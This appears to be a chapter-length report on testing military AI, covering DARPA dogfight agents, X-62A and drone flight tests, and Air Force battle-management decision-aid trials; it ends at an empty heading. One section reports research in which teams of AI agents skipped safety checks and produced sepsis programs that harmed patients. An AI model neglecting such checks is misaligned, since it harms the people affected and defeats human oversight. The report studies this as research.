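DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. Its test problem was the dogfight, a close fight in which the pilots can see each other. In August 2020, eight teams entered AI pilots in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16s. The winning AI then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

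The runner-up is the better documented entry. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Lockheed Martin team built it. Three neural networks each learned to fly a particular part of the fight, and a fourth chose which one flew at any moment. The chosen network set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. This AI pilot won all five of its fights against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course.

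Nobody fired a simulated bullet. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree cone extending from its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3,000 − d)/2,500

or 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.1 at 2,750 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet. An untrained network would hardly ever hit the cone by luck, so Pope and colleagues added smaller rewards for getting into a good position, based on what fighter pilots know.

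These rules require very precise flying, because the cone is only about 35 feet across at 1,000 feet. But the simulator made the task easier by giving each AI pilot its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor noise. With a hypothetical sideways error of 50 feet at that range, an AI pilot aiming at the reported position would have pointed almost 3 degrees away from its opponent and done no damage. The 5–0 score is good evidence that networks can learn a hard flying game, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform in a fight where the aircraft must first find its opponent.

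Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the AI pilots for the later ACE flights learned on their own in "billions" of simulations instead of from records of human engagements. Such training usually relies on self-play, in which a network fights copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. However, the network may be unable to counter a move that none of its copies ever tried.

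Hefron said the AI consistently beat human pilots in these simulations, which had no rules on how "not to break the airplane". Being able to exceed structural limits is a considerable advantage. In a level turn at 400 knots, a jet limited to 9 g has a turn radius of about 1,580 feet. If the simulated jet could pull 12 g without damage, its radius would be only about 1,180 feet, and it could turn inside any opponent at the same speed that kept to 9 g. The developers had to add structural limits before the live flights, so the AI that flew was more restricted than the one that won in simulation.

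### The gap between simulation and flight

*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's skill transfers to a real aircraft only to the extent that the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons resemble the real ones. Teams therefore add an intermediate step between simulation and flight. Search, an Air Force test pilot, writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that ACE teams first ran their agents entirely in software, then connected real aircraft hardware to the simulation, and only then flew.

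*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the kind of problem these steps are meant to catch. An experimental interceptor drone's learned controller did badly in its first flights, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the controller or the perception system was at fault. They took perception out of the test by using a virtual target. The drone could then intercept the target, and it flew much as it had in simulation.

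In the earlier flights, the controller received data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second. Training engagements also ended when the drone reached its target, but in the air the drone passed through the virtual target and kept going. In three of the six flights against a stationary target, it then turned hard to find the target again. Engineers could have discovered the slow data by testing the drone's computer on a bench, but they would have needed a simulation that continued after the hit to discover the hard turn.

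ACE's agents first flew a real fighter in early December 2022, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each supplied different software, and a safety pilot aboard could take over. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours under AI control.

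The opponents and weapons in these flights were still simulated. Hefron said his team had no major problems but found "some differences" from the simulations, which he said were expected. DARPA's account omits the size and cause of these differences, which an outsider would need to judge how far to trust the next simulation.

DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, which Hefron said saved a year or more. The decision worked out, but it meant that any early mistakes would put a one-of-a-kind jet at risk instead of a cheaper aircraft.

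### The 2023 dogfights

In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The team had the AI fly defensively at first, then attack, and finally fly nose to nose against the other jet. Some fights began with one aircraft at a disadvantage. The safety pilots could independently disconnect the AI with a switch but never used it in the dogfights, according to the official release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

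The release says the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other "at 1,200 miles per hour". This is probably the closing speed, with each aircraft flying at about 600. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the jets flew at Mach 2, which is hard to believe of a dogfight. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, aircraft 2,000 feet apart would meet in just over a second. A safety pilot would have very little time to notice a bad turn and prevent a collision, so most of the protection had to come from the rules of the fight and the earlier testing.

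Accounts also differ on how many flights there were. Directly after describing the progress from installation to the first dogfights, Kohler writes that "in total" the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, which suggests that the 21 include the dogfights. The magazine, reporting a briefing by Hefron and the Test Pilot School's commandant, puts all 21 before the dogfights. The official wording seems the safer guide, but the number of dogfights is unknown either way.

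Hefron also said that pilots never had to take control from the AI during the run-up. If that was true of all 21 flights, and the flights were independent, pilots might still need to take over in up to 13 per cent of flights. The true rate could be higher, because this estimate assumes that the same software flew all 21 times. Changes to the code averaged nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the version that fought the F-16 may have flown only a few times before.

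Hefron declined to disclose who won the dogfights, citing classification. The public evidence therefore supports only the claim that, under strict test rules, a learned pilot could fly close to another aircraft without hitting it. This was an achievement, as F-16s and F/A-18s had been in dozens of mid-air collisions over the past few decades, according to Col. James Valpiani, the commandant. The evidence doesn't show whether the AI fought well, but the team didn't regard that as the main question. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said "Dogfighting was the problem to solve" so that testing of AI in the air could begin. DARPA was also using the programme to measure how far pilots trusted the AI (see "How pilots come to trust the system, and how trust is measured").

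### Dodging simulated missiles

A later X-62A project, Have Remy, examined what changes between simulation and flight. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin through 2025 on AI that evades missiles. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best moved to a medium-fidelity simulator and then a high-fidelity one, where students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five agents reached the last stage, which consisted of about six flights in autumn 2025.

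The random variation, which engineers call domain randomisation, helps protect against errors in the simulator. Suppose the engineers think the real jet starts to roll 0.2 seconds after a command, but they aren't certain. They can train the agent on delays between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. An agent that copes with the whole range should cope with the real delay, as long as the real delay falls within that range. However, it may fly more cautiously than an agent trained on the exact figure.

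In the flight tests, the crew took off by hand, picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took it back when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Most manoeuvres looked familiar, but once an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, a wide outside turn that lifted the crew out of their seats.

That could be a clever tactic that human pilots avoid because negative g is so unpleasant, or a trick that works only against the simulator's version of a missile. The flight didn't show which, because the missile was simulated in the air as well. Have Remy tested the mathematical model of the F-16, but not the model of the missile.

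Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points and "robust" transfer from simulation to flight. The company also tested software that compares how an agent flies in the air with how it flew in simulation. It could recreate the in-flight behaviour in the simulator and send an update to the aircraft within hours. The comparison software seems the most useful product of the work, because a wingman's squadron could run the same check on every new version of the wingman's software. Neither account gives a figure for how closely flight matched simulation, or for how many missiles the agents dodged. Participants said dodging missiles wasn't the goal, since some scenarios were impossible to survive.

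### Real sensors

Search explains that in the ACE dogfights, the AI agent received all the data it needed from the other aircraft, in fewer than 100 numbers, so it didn't have to look for its opponent. An enemy fighter won't transmit its position, and a fighter's own sensors might deliver megabits of data every second, with errors. For example, a radar warning receiver can report threats that aren't there, and an infrared camera can lose a target that doesn't stand out against the sky. Search also lists contested conditions and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A flights left out.

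The Air Force and Lockheed Martin began to address the sensor problem in April 2026 with the HAVE HEAT project. The X-62A carried an infrared search and track pod, which detects heat and, unlike radar, emits no signal that could reveal the aircraft. The pod tracked a real T-38 jet trainer and fed the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept the T-38. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* notes that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs.

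Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 intercepts in eight flights and calls the AI reliable. But it omits the number of failed attempts, and 27 successes in 28 tries would be much stronger evidence of reliability than 27 in 60. The company also doesn't say whether the T-38 tried to escape. HAVE HEAT does show that an agent can fly a fighter on data from a real sensor, which ACE had not shown.

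A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator. A human flew the same jet when Singletary and colleagues tested their Guardrails filter, so HAVE HOLIDAYS adds a test of safety limits with an AI pilot, but no results are public. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that an upgrade will add a radar and modern data links to the jet.

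### Several aircraft at once

Only one X-62A exists, so it can't show how AI pilots work together. Project VENOM, which ACE started, has converted six ordinary F-16s for this purpose. Engineers added an automatic throttle and a switch that passes control between pilot and AI.

VENOM's simulations began in 2024 with one-against-one fights and moved on to two against two, both within and beyond visual range, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. Months of ground tests on the engines, new equipment and instruments followed. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) dates the first check flights to June 2026 and the first flights under AI control to July.

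The jets will serve Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the DARPA programme that follows ACE. AIR aims at fights beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side, and eventually at pilots who direct teams of uncrewed jets. Search adds that AIR will deal with incomplete information and with conditions that drift from those in training.

Adding aircraft is not enough to produce teamwork. Research on larger formations still tends to reward each agent individually, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*. If two wingmen face two enemy fighters and each earns a point for every fighter it destroys, both will chase the nearer one, and neither has a reason to cover the other or watch the second enemy. Developers could give the pair a shared score instead, but then a wingman that did nothing would collect points for its partner's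 work, and it would be hard to distinguish good moves from lucky ones during training.

DARPA (2026) published no performance figures when it announced the July flights, so the announcement mainly shows that the test aircraft are ready. Valpiani, then the manager of AIR, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of war.

### A crash soon after take-off

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. (The company first gave the date as 7 April.) Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a review by the company and the Air Force attributed the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, technical authorities approved the change,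 and flights resumed on 21 May.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the fault was in the flight autonomy, not the mission autonomy. The crash is therefore evidence against the idea that flight autonomy is the settled part of the system, but not against learned tactics.

General Atomics has flown its standard autopilot on close to 700,000 sorties, but that autopilot suits drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A has a new one, so the old autopilot's record was no help in judging it. After the aircraft had returned to the air, company president David Alexander said the new autopilot had made only about 43 flights (Trimble, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

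The new autopilot uses inversion, which means that it works backwards. It contains equations for how the aircraft responds to its controls, and it solves them to find the control movements that will produce the commanded manoeuvre. Those equations need the right weight and centre of gravity. With invented figures, suppose the wings produce 8,000 pounds of lift and the autopilot places the centre of gravity half a foot from its true position. The lift then pitches the nose with a moment of

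8,000 × 0.5 = 4,000 foot-pounds

that the autopilot didn't plan for. It can correct for this once it senses the nose moving, but just after take-off an aircraft has little height in which to recover. The company has not said how large the real error was.

Such a mistake can easily go unnoticed in a simulator. If engineers put the same wrong weight into the simulated aircraft and the autopilot, the aircraft flies perfectly. The AI flights on crewed jets probably wouldn't have revealed the mistake either, because a human pilot handles takeoff in Have Remy and VENOM. A runtime monitor wouldn't necessarily help, because its backup manoeuvre has to go through the autopilot, which may fly that manoeuvre incorrectly if it has the wrong weight.

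The Air Force took the crash as support for its strategy. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter programmes, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". That is reasonable, because with no pilot aboard, a crash means lost money and time, and it is far better to find a bad weight calculation while testing over the desert than while flying beside an F-22.

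Wolfe (2026), in *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap*, argued against applying Silicon Valley's motto "fail fast" to flight testing. When software fails, the failure costs little and engineers can run the program again within minutes. An air force with a few expensive prototypes may have to halt the testing it meant to speed up, as happened with the YFQ-42A, which stayed on the ground for 45 days.

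Helfrich replied that the programme never paused, because Anduril's YFQ-44A kept flying. Having two makers protects the schedule, but flight hours on the YFQ-44A provide no evidence about the YFQ-42A's autopilot. The Air Force ordered both types into production on 17 June, 27 days after the YFQ-42A returned to the air. Accepting risk in testing makes sense only if the testing finishes before squadrons depend on the aircraft, and those dates left little time for further YFQ-42A testing before the order.

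The YFQ-44A flights in April also took the programme into the last stage. Airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit, not engineers or test pilots, flew several sorties from Edwards Air Force Base to work out how to deploy and support the aircraft. Such crews find faults that specialists unconsciously avoid. A squadron changes fuel and weapons loads between sorties, often in a hurry, so any aircraft whose autopilot relies on the correct weight needs a way to catch a wrong weight entry. Emerald Flag, the exercise that began in December 2026, is the first chance to see both types under that pressure.

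### The Gripen E and the MQ-28

Sweden moved early to flight tests with real opponents and sensors. Saab and the German company Helsing flew Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, on a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. On the third flight, it faced a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range, as described in TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). The Gripen E's sensors tracked the other jet, with help from an airborne radar aircraft. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles.

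The team varied the starting distance, speeds and angle of approach. In some runs it cut off data from the command network to see whether Centaur could manage without it. The test was better designed than most published American ones because it changed one source of information at a time. But Saab released no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much worse Centaur did without the network. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, said only that "it is not a given" that a human would beat an AI-supported opponent.

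Saab has since revealed that it has been flying its own AI agents on the Gripen E for about two years. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that one controlled the aircraft in air combat scenarios. *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (AIN, 2026) lists other tasks, including assessing bomb damage and denying an area to the enemy. Peter Nilsson, who runs Saab's advanced programmes, told journalists that the agents were ready for operational use and were delayed only by the customer's ability to absorb them.

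That is a strong claim to make without results, and the company's customer has good reason to ask for them. Saab's new computing centre can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time that 1,200 runs used to take. This will make training much faster, but every run will share any errors in the simulator. The two years of flying gave Saab a chance to measure those errors, and a published comparison of simulated and real flights would support its claim better than the number of runs does.

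Australia's MQ-28 has gone further with weapons. In December 2025, Boeing announced that one had destroyed a fighter-sized target drone with an AIM-120 missile near Woomera in South Australia. An F/A-18F tracked the target with its sensors, and the crew of an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot. The test measured whether three aircraft could share a track and whether the missile would hit, which is more than the YFQ-44A's later shot at a digital target could measure. It provided little evidence about mission autonomy, since people had found and chosen the target with the help of another aircraft's sensors. A single hit, like the one Turkey's Kızılelma had scored the month before, also can't establish how often such shots would succeed.

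## Testing AI advice on battle management

Testers have to judge a decision aid by its advice, because it doesn't fly the aircraft. The US Air Force has been doing this in Las Vegas since April 2025, in a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the best-known result, one AI tool produced sound plans 97 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for human crews. Several conditions of that comparison favoured the tool, and the Air Force hasn't published the underlying data.

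### How an aid turns tracks into plans

The trials follow a scheme called the Transformational Model, which an Air Force team developed in 2022. It divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, and each decision feeds the next, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. A company can therefore write a small program for one decision without having to automate a whole headquarters. The trials have concentrated on three of the 13:

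1. "Perceive actionable entity" works out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable for each track. For an enemy fighter, these might be to attack it, jam it or keep watching.
2. "Match effectors" ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action.
3. "Generate battle courses of action" takes each match and adds whatever else the plan needs, such as a tanker, a jammer, a data link and timings.

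To advise on battle management, an aid needs the tracks, each friendly unit's remaining fuel and weapons, the weather, the rules of engagement and the commander's aim. It also needs reference data, such as each missile's chance of defeating each type of target.

The companies haven't disclosed how their tools rank options, but a simple aid could use a score like this:

score = (chance of success × value of target) − cost of weapon

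Suppose a target is worth 10 points. An infrared-guided missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, and using it subtracts 1 point, so it scores 7. A radar-guided missile has a 70 per cent chance and subtracts 2 points, so it scores 5, and the aid recommends the infrared missile. But thick cloud blocks infrared. If cloud cuts the infrared missile's chance to 10 per cent, its true score is 0. An aid that does not account for cloud will still give it 7 and rank it above the radar-guided missile.

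Other errors can enter earlier. A track may have the wrong label because the perception software made a mistake or an enemy planted false data (see "Deception and tampering by an adversary"). The list of weapons may be out of date. The 10 points are somebody's estimate of what the commander wants, and a commander protecting a tanker would choose different values from one hunting bombers. Two sound plans can also be impossible to carry out together, for example if both need the only tanker.

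### Faster by how much?

The first trial, in April 2025, tested AI advice on which actions to take. Four companies and a team of military programmers wrote tools for American and Canadian battle managers. The programmers came from the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, the Air Force battle lab that hosts the series. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how the battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual equipment, then through a similar one with the new software.

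With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time. The tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the people did alone, and produced three times as many valid solutions. The Air Force said machine errors were "on par with human error", which could mean the number of errors or the error rate. Suppose the crew alone had given 30 valid answers and 10 wrong ones. Software that gave 90 valid answers would have given 30 wrong ones if the rates were equal, but only 10 if the numbers were equal. The unaided run came first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

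DASH 2, in July 2025, moved on to matching weapons with targets. Six companies and the military programmers took part. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the trials, told reporters that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this was a 400-fold difference in speed. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, instead told DefenseScoop that the machines were "sixteen-fold faster", as DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports. His figure doesn't match Claude's times, however one does the sum:

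| What the ratio compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a set of options | 960 seconds ÷ 8 seconds | 120-fold |
| Time per option | 320 seconds ÷ 0.8 seconds | 400-fold |
| Ohlund's figure | Not published | 16-fold |

Ohlund may have been timing the whole task, including the time a person took to choose. A sixteen-fold improvement would cut 16 minutes to 60 seconds, of which the software would take eight and the person 52. He may also have averaged across all the tools or used a different baseline, since one battle manager estimated the unaided time at about ten minutes. The Air Force hasn't explained the sixteen-fold figure.

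The reported numbers of options are also inconsistent. Ten options against three is roughly a threefold increase, but the official figure was thirtyfold. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If that was thirty times the human output, people produced about ten options per problem, or 200 in the hour. At Claude's rate of three every 16 minutes, a crew would have produced about 11 in that time. The software was clearly much faster than the people, but these figures are a poor guide to how much time it would save in a battle.

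### A missile that can't see through cloud

Claude also said that some of the software's options in DASH 2 weren't completely viable, giving the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* classes this as a hallucination, a term for invented AI output, but in Claude's example the software had failed to account for the weather. A battle manager may find such an omission harder to notice than an invention, because everything in the plan is real.

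It isn't clear why the software left the cloud out. The programmers may have given it a forecast but no rule for using one, which they could fix by adding a line of code. Or it may never have received a forecast. Claude blamed the algorithms and the lack of time for checks in a two-week sprint. But Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the simulation used in the series couldn't fully represent weather, so staff introduced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. If the forecast was only announced in the room, the programmers would have had to connect the software to a weather feed as well as write the rule.

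A single correction to one company's tool would have raised the share of valid options from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent, so at least two-thirds of its bad options had the same cause. A fault like this is easy to fix once somebody finds it. Until then, it can affect several suggestions at once, and a battle manager who rejects the first may well pick another with the same fault. The higher figure is an estimate, and the official accounts don't mention a rerun with the corrected tool.

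Officials said the software was about as accurate as people in DASH 2. That is reassuring only if the people were accurate, and officials published no human score for that trial, though they did for the next one.

### 97 per cent against 48 per cent

In September 2025, DASH 3 tested whole courses of action. Six companies and the military programmers again supplied the tools, and British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. The problems ranged from tasks familiar to air crews, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, to unfamiliar ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

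People typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took under a minute, and the best of them scored 97 per cent. Henley's account doesn't define either term, but "viable" presumably means that the units could carry out the plan, and "tactically valid" that an expert would consider it sound. The account also doesn't identify the judges or give the number of options they scored.

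A tool with one bad option in 33 would score 97 per cent. But even if all 33 were independent, its true rate of bad options could be as high as 13.6 per cent, by the exact version of the calculation behind the 3/n rule.

Ohlund gave several other caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, including that the 97 per cent was the best tool's score. The Air Force hasn't published the other scores. Picking the best of several scores exaggerates the winner's ability. Suppose all seven teams had equally good tools that produced valid options 85 per cent of the time, and the judges scored 20 options from each. The highest of the seven scores would average about 95 per cent through luck alone. A buyer can reasonably want the best tool, but should test it again on new problems before believing its score.

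People and software started from the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of weapon performance. The winning company had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into something its algorithm could use. In DASH 2, a battle manager had seen tools give inaccurate results or fail to recognise a message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force needed to organise its data better. The software therefore scored 97 per cent with clean data, and a squadron can't assume that its own data will be as clean.

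The people worked under several handicaps. They had an hour to solve problems that involved other services' equipment, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and weapons data they knew, because getting new software approved for the classified systems could have taken months.

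Some of these handicaps would exist in a war. Crews would be under pressure and would have to use ships, satellites and jammers they hadn't trained with, so a tool that keeps the whole briefing in memory would be useful. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, said he would automatically think of an RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft if he needed to investigate something. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. But the 48 per cent figure doesn't measure how experienced staff perform on familiar problems, where the gap would probably be smaller.

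Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 battle-management decisions. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at the start of the trial but came to value the tools, described some of their output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point.

The low human score casts doubt on the Air Force's main safeguard, which is human review. Claude said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the software's plans. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, but a crew that writes sound plans only 48 per cent of the time may miss many of the faults in the software's plans. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle network programmes, wants to begin with narrow uses in which people still have a good idea of what the answer should be, according to Air & Space Forces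 Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. That is sensible, but at least at first it excludes the unfamiliar problems where DASH 3 suggests people need the most help.

### Three hundred options for every problem

A tool that produces 300 options per problem can be right most of the time and still produce a lot of bad advice. The table below applies three validity rates to that number. It assumes that the ranking is unrelated to validity, so a bad option is as likely to come first as last. (The combination is hypothetical: the 300 options and the two lower rates come from DASH 2, and the 97 per cent comes from a different tool in DASH 3.)

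| Valid options | Bad options out of 300 | Chance that the top option is bad | Chance that the top three are all valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 30% | 34% |
| 90% | 30 | 10% | 73% |
| 97% | 9 | 3% | 91% |

A battle manager who always accepted the top option would choose, on average, six bad plans in 20 problems at 70 per cent validity and 0.6 at 97 per cent. Listing another 299 options would not change these averages.

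A good ranking could reduce this risk to almost nothing. If the 70 per cent tool ranked all its 210 valid options above its 90 bad ones, its top choice would always be valid. But if the 97 per cent tool ranked its nine bad options first, every recommendation that the battle manager had time to read could be wrong. This could plausibly happen, because software that ignores a constraint overrates the options that break it, as with the infrared missile that scored 7 instead of 0. A validity rate averaged over 300 options would not reveal this problem. Testers should therefore report the validity of the first option, or of the first three, as well as the average.

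People also don't have time to check 300 options. If a battle manager needs 20 seconds per option, checking them all would take 100 minutes per problem. With 20 problems in an hour, the manager has three minutes for each, enough to check nine options. Checking also reduces the gain in speed. Eight seconds of computing plus three minutes of checking comes to 188 seconds, which is about five times faster than 16 minutes. Without checking, it would be 120 times faster.

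Software can do part of the checking, because an option's viability depends largely on facts that programmers can check with ordinary rules, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel, the missile is in stock and the seeker works in the forecast weather. Suppose such a filter rejects 90 per cent of the bad options and 5 per cent of the good ones. From 210 good options and 90 bad, it leaves about 200 good and nine bad, which raises the share of valid options from 70 to about 96 per cent.

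Generating many options helps here, because if a strict filter wrongly rejects ten of 210 good options, 200 remain. A large set may also include a plan that nobody would have considered, though 300 options could equally be three plans with slightly different timings. This kind of filter cannot determine whether a feasible plan is good tactics, so a person still has to check, and someone who has accepted 50 good recommendations in a row may stop looking closely (see "How pilots come to trust the system, and how trust is measured").

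### Three tools in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a trial called MASH. Tools from different companies chose the actions, matched the weapons and built the courses of action. "Orchestrator" software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data from one tool to the next. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that six companies and military programmers from the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis took part, Space Force personnel worked alongside the battle managers, and four allied nations observed.

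Capt. Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could complete five or six in that time with the software (about ten minutes each). As in DASH 1, the crew had more practice by the time it used the tools. Ohlund said that data analysis was "ongoing" and that early trends resembled the previous results, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Neither account includes a validity rate.

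A validity rate is especially important for a chain, because errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the plan, then the whole chain is right

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 91 per cent

of the time. With three tools at 90 per cent, the figure is 73 per cent. A chain that covered all 13 battle-management decisions at 97 per cent each would be right only 67 per cent of the time. A later tool may catch an earlier mistake, which would improve these figures, but it can do so only if it receives enough information to notice.

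Suppose the first tool mistakes a decoy for a fighter and recommends an attack. The second picks the best missile for a fighter, and the third adds a jammer and a tanker. The finished plan may look more convincing than the original mistake because it includes timings and a fuel plan. If the first tool gave only a 55 per cent probability that the track was a fighter but passed on just the word "fighter", the later tools could not account for the doubt and the battle manager would not know about it. Each tool should therefore pass on its confidence and the source of its data along with its answer.

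The connections between companies' systems can also introduce errors. One company might use "available" for any aircraft that isn't under repair, while another uses it only for aircraft that are armed and in the air. Even if the orchestrator transfers the word correctly, the plan could still include an aircraft parked in a hangar.

Allowing one company's tool to be swapped for another's also increases the amount of testing needed. With three products for each of three functions, there are 27 possible chains of tools. A good score for one chain doesn't show that the other 26 work, because a new first tool may make mistakes that the second has never had to handle.

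### Why teams of AI agents check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents often did less checking than one agent working alone, so adding AI components may not catch more mistakes. In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The experiment compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same language model.

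With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

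The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes a problem is someone else's job. Compared with single agents, the Mythos Preview teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix it after noticing. Across the five models, single agents outscored teams by an average of 24 points. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

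The adjustment may overstate the effect. The AI model that identified the behaviours from transcripts already had each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for every label, but the outcome could still have influenced its labels. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap less well.

Neither a group chat nor extra reviewers reliably helped, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a document at the start defining what "safe" meant.

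Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on software and consulting tasks. The tools in MASH worked in a fixed order and may not all have been language-model agents, so the result may not apply directly to them. It may apply better to the companies behind the tools, because each can show that its own tool did its step correctly, but none is responsible for whether the final plan makes sense. The Air Force could give that responsibility to one team with the authority to reject any plan. The government owns the orchestrator, so a final check would fit well there. The check should compare the finished plan with the original tracks, stocks and weather, because comparing it with the previous tool's output would not catch the first tool's mistake.

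### The July 2026 trial

The most recent DASH took place in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The tools had to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Henley's U.S. Air Force article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley describes harder scenarios than before, with rules of engagement that changed during the run. Software measured each run as it happened, with and without the companies' tools, so that crews and developers could see the tools' effect immediately.

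The Air Force therefore has the measurements, but the official account, released in September, includes no speed or validity figures. According to the account, the trial supported the view that battle managers in the air and space services face the same mental demands, and that a well-designed tool can reduce them. Both conclusions are plausible, but neither shows whether the advice was good.

No full technical report on any of these trials appears to be public. The best available numbers come from press releases and interviews, several of which describe the results as initial. British and Canadian operators took part in DASH 3, but all the published scores come from the US Air Force. The Air Force kept the data unclassified so that companies and allies could take part, which makes secrecy harder to justify here, although some is understandable when a trial reveals weaknesses in tactics.

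### What a stronger test would need

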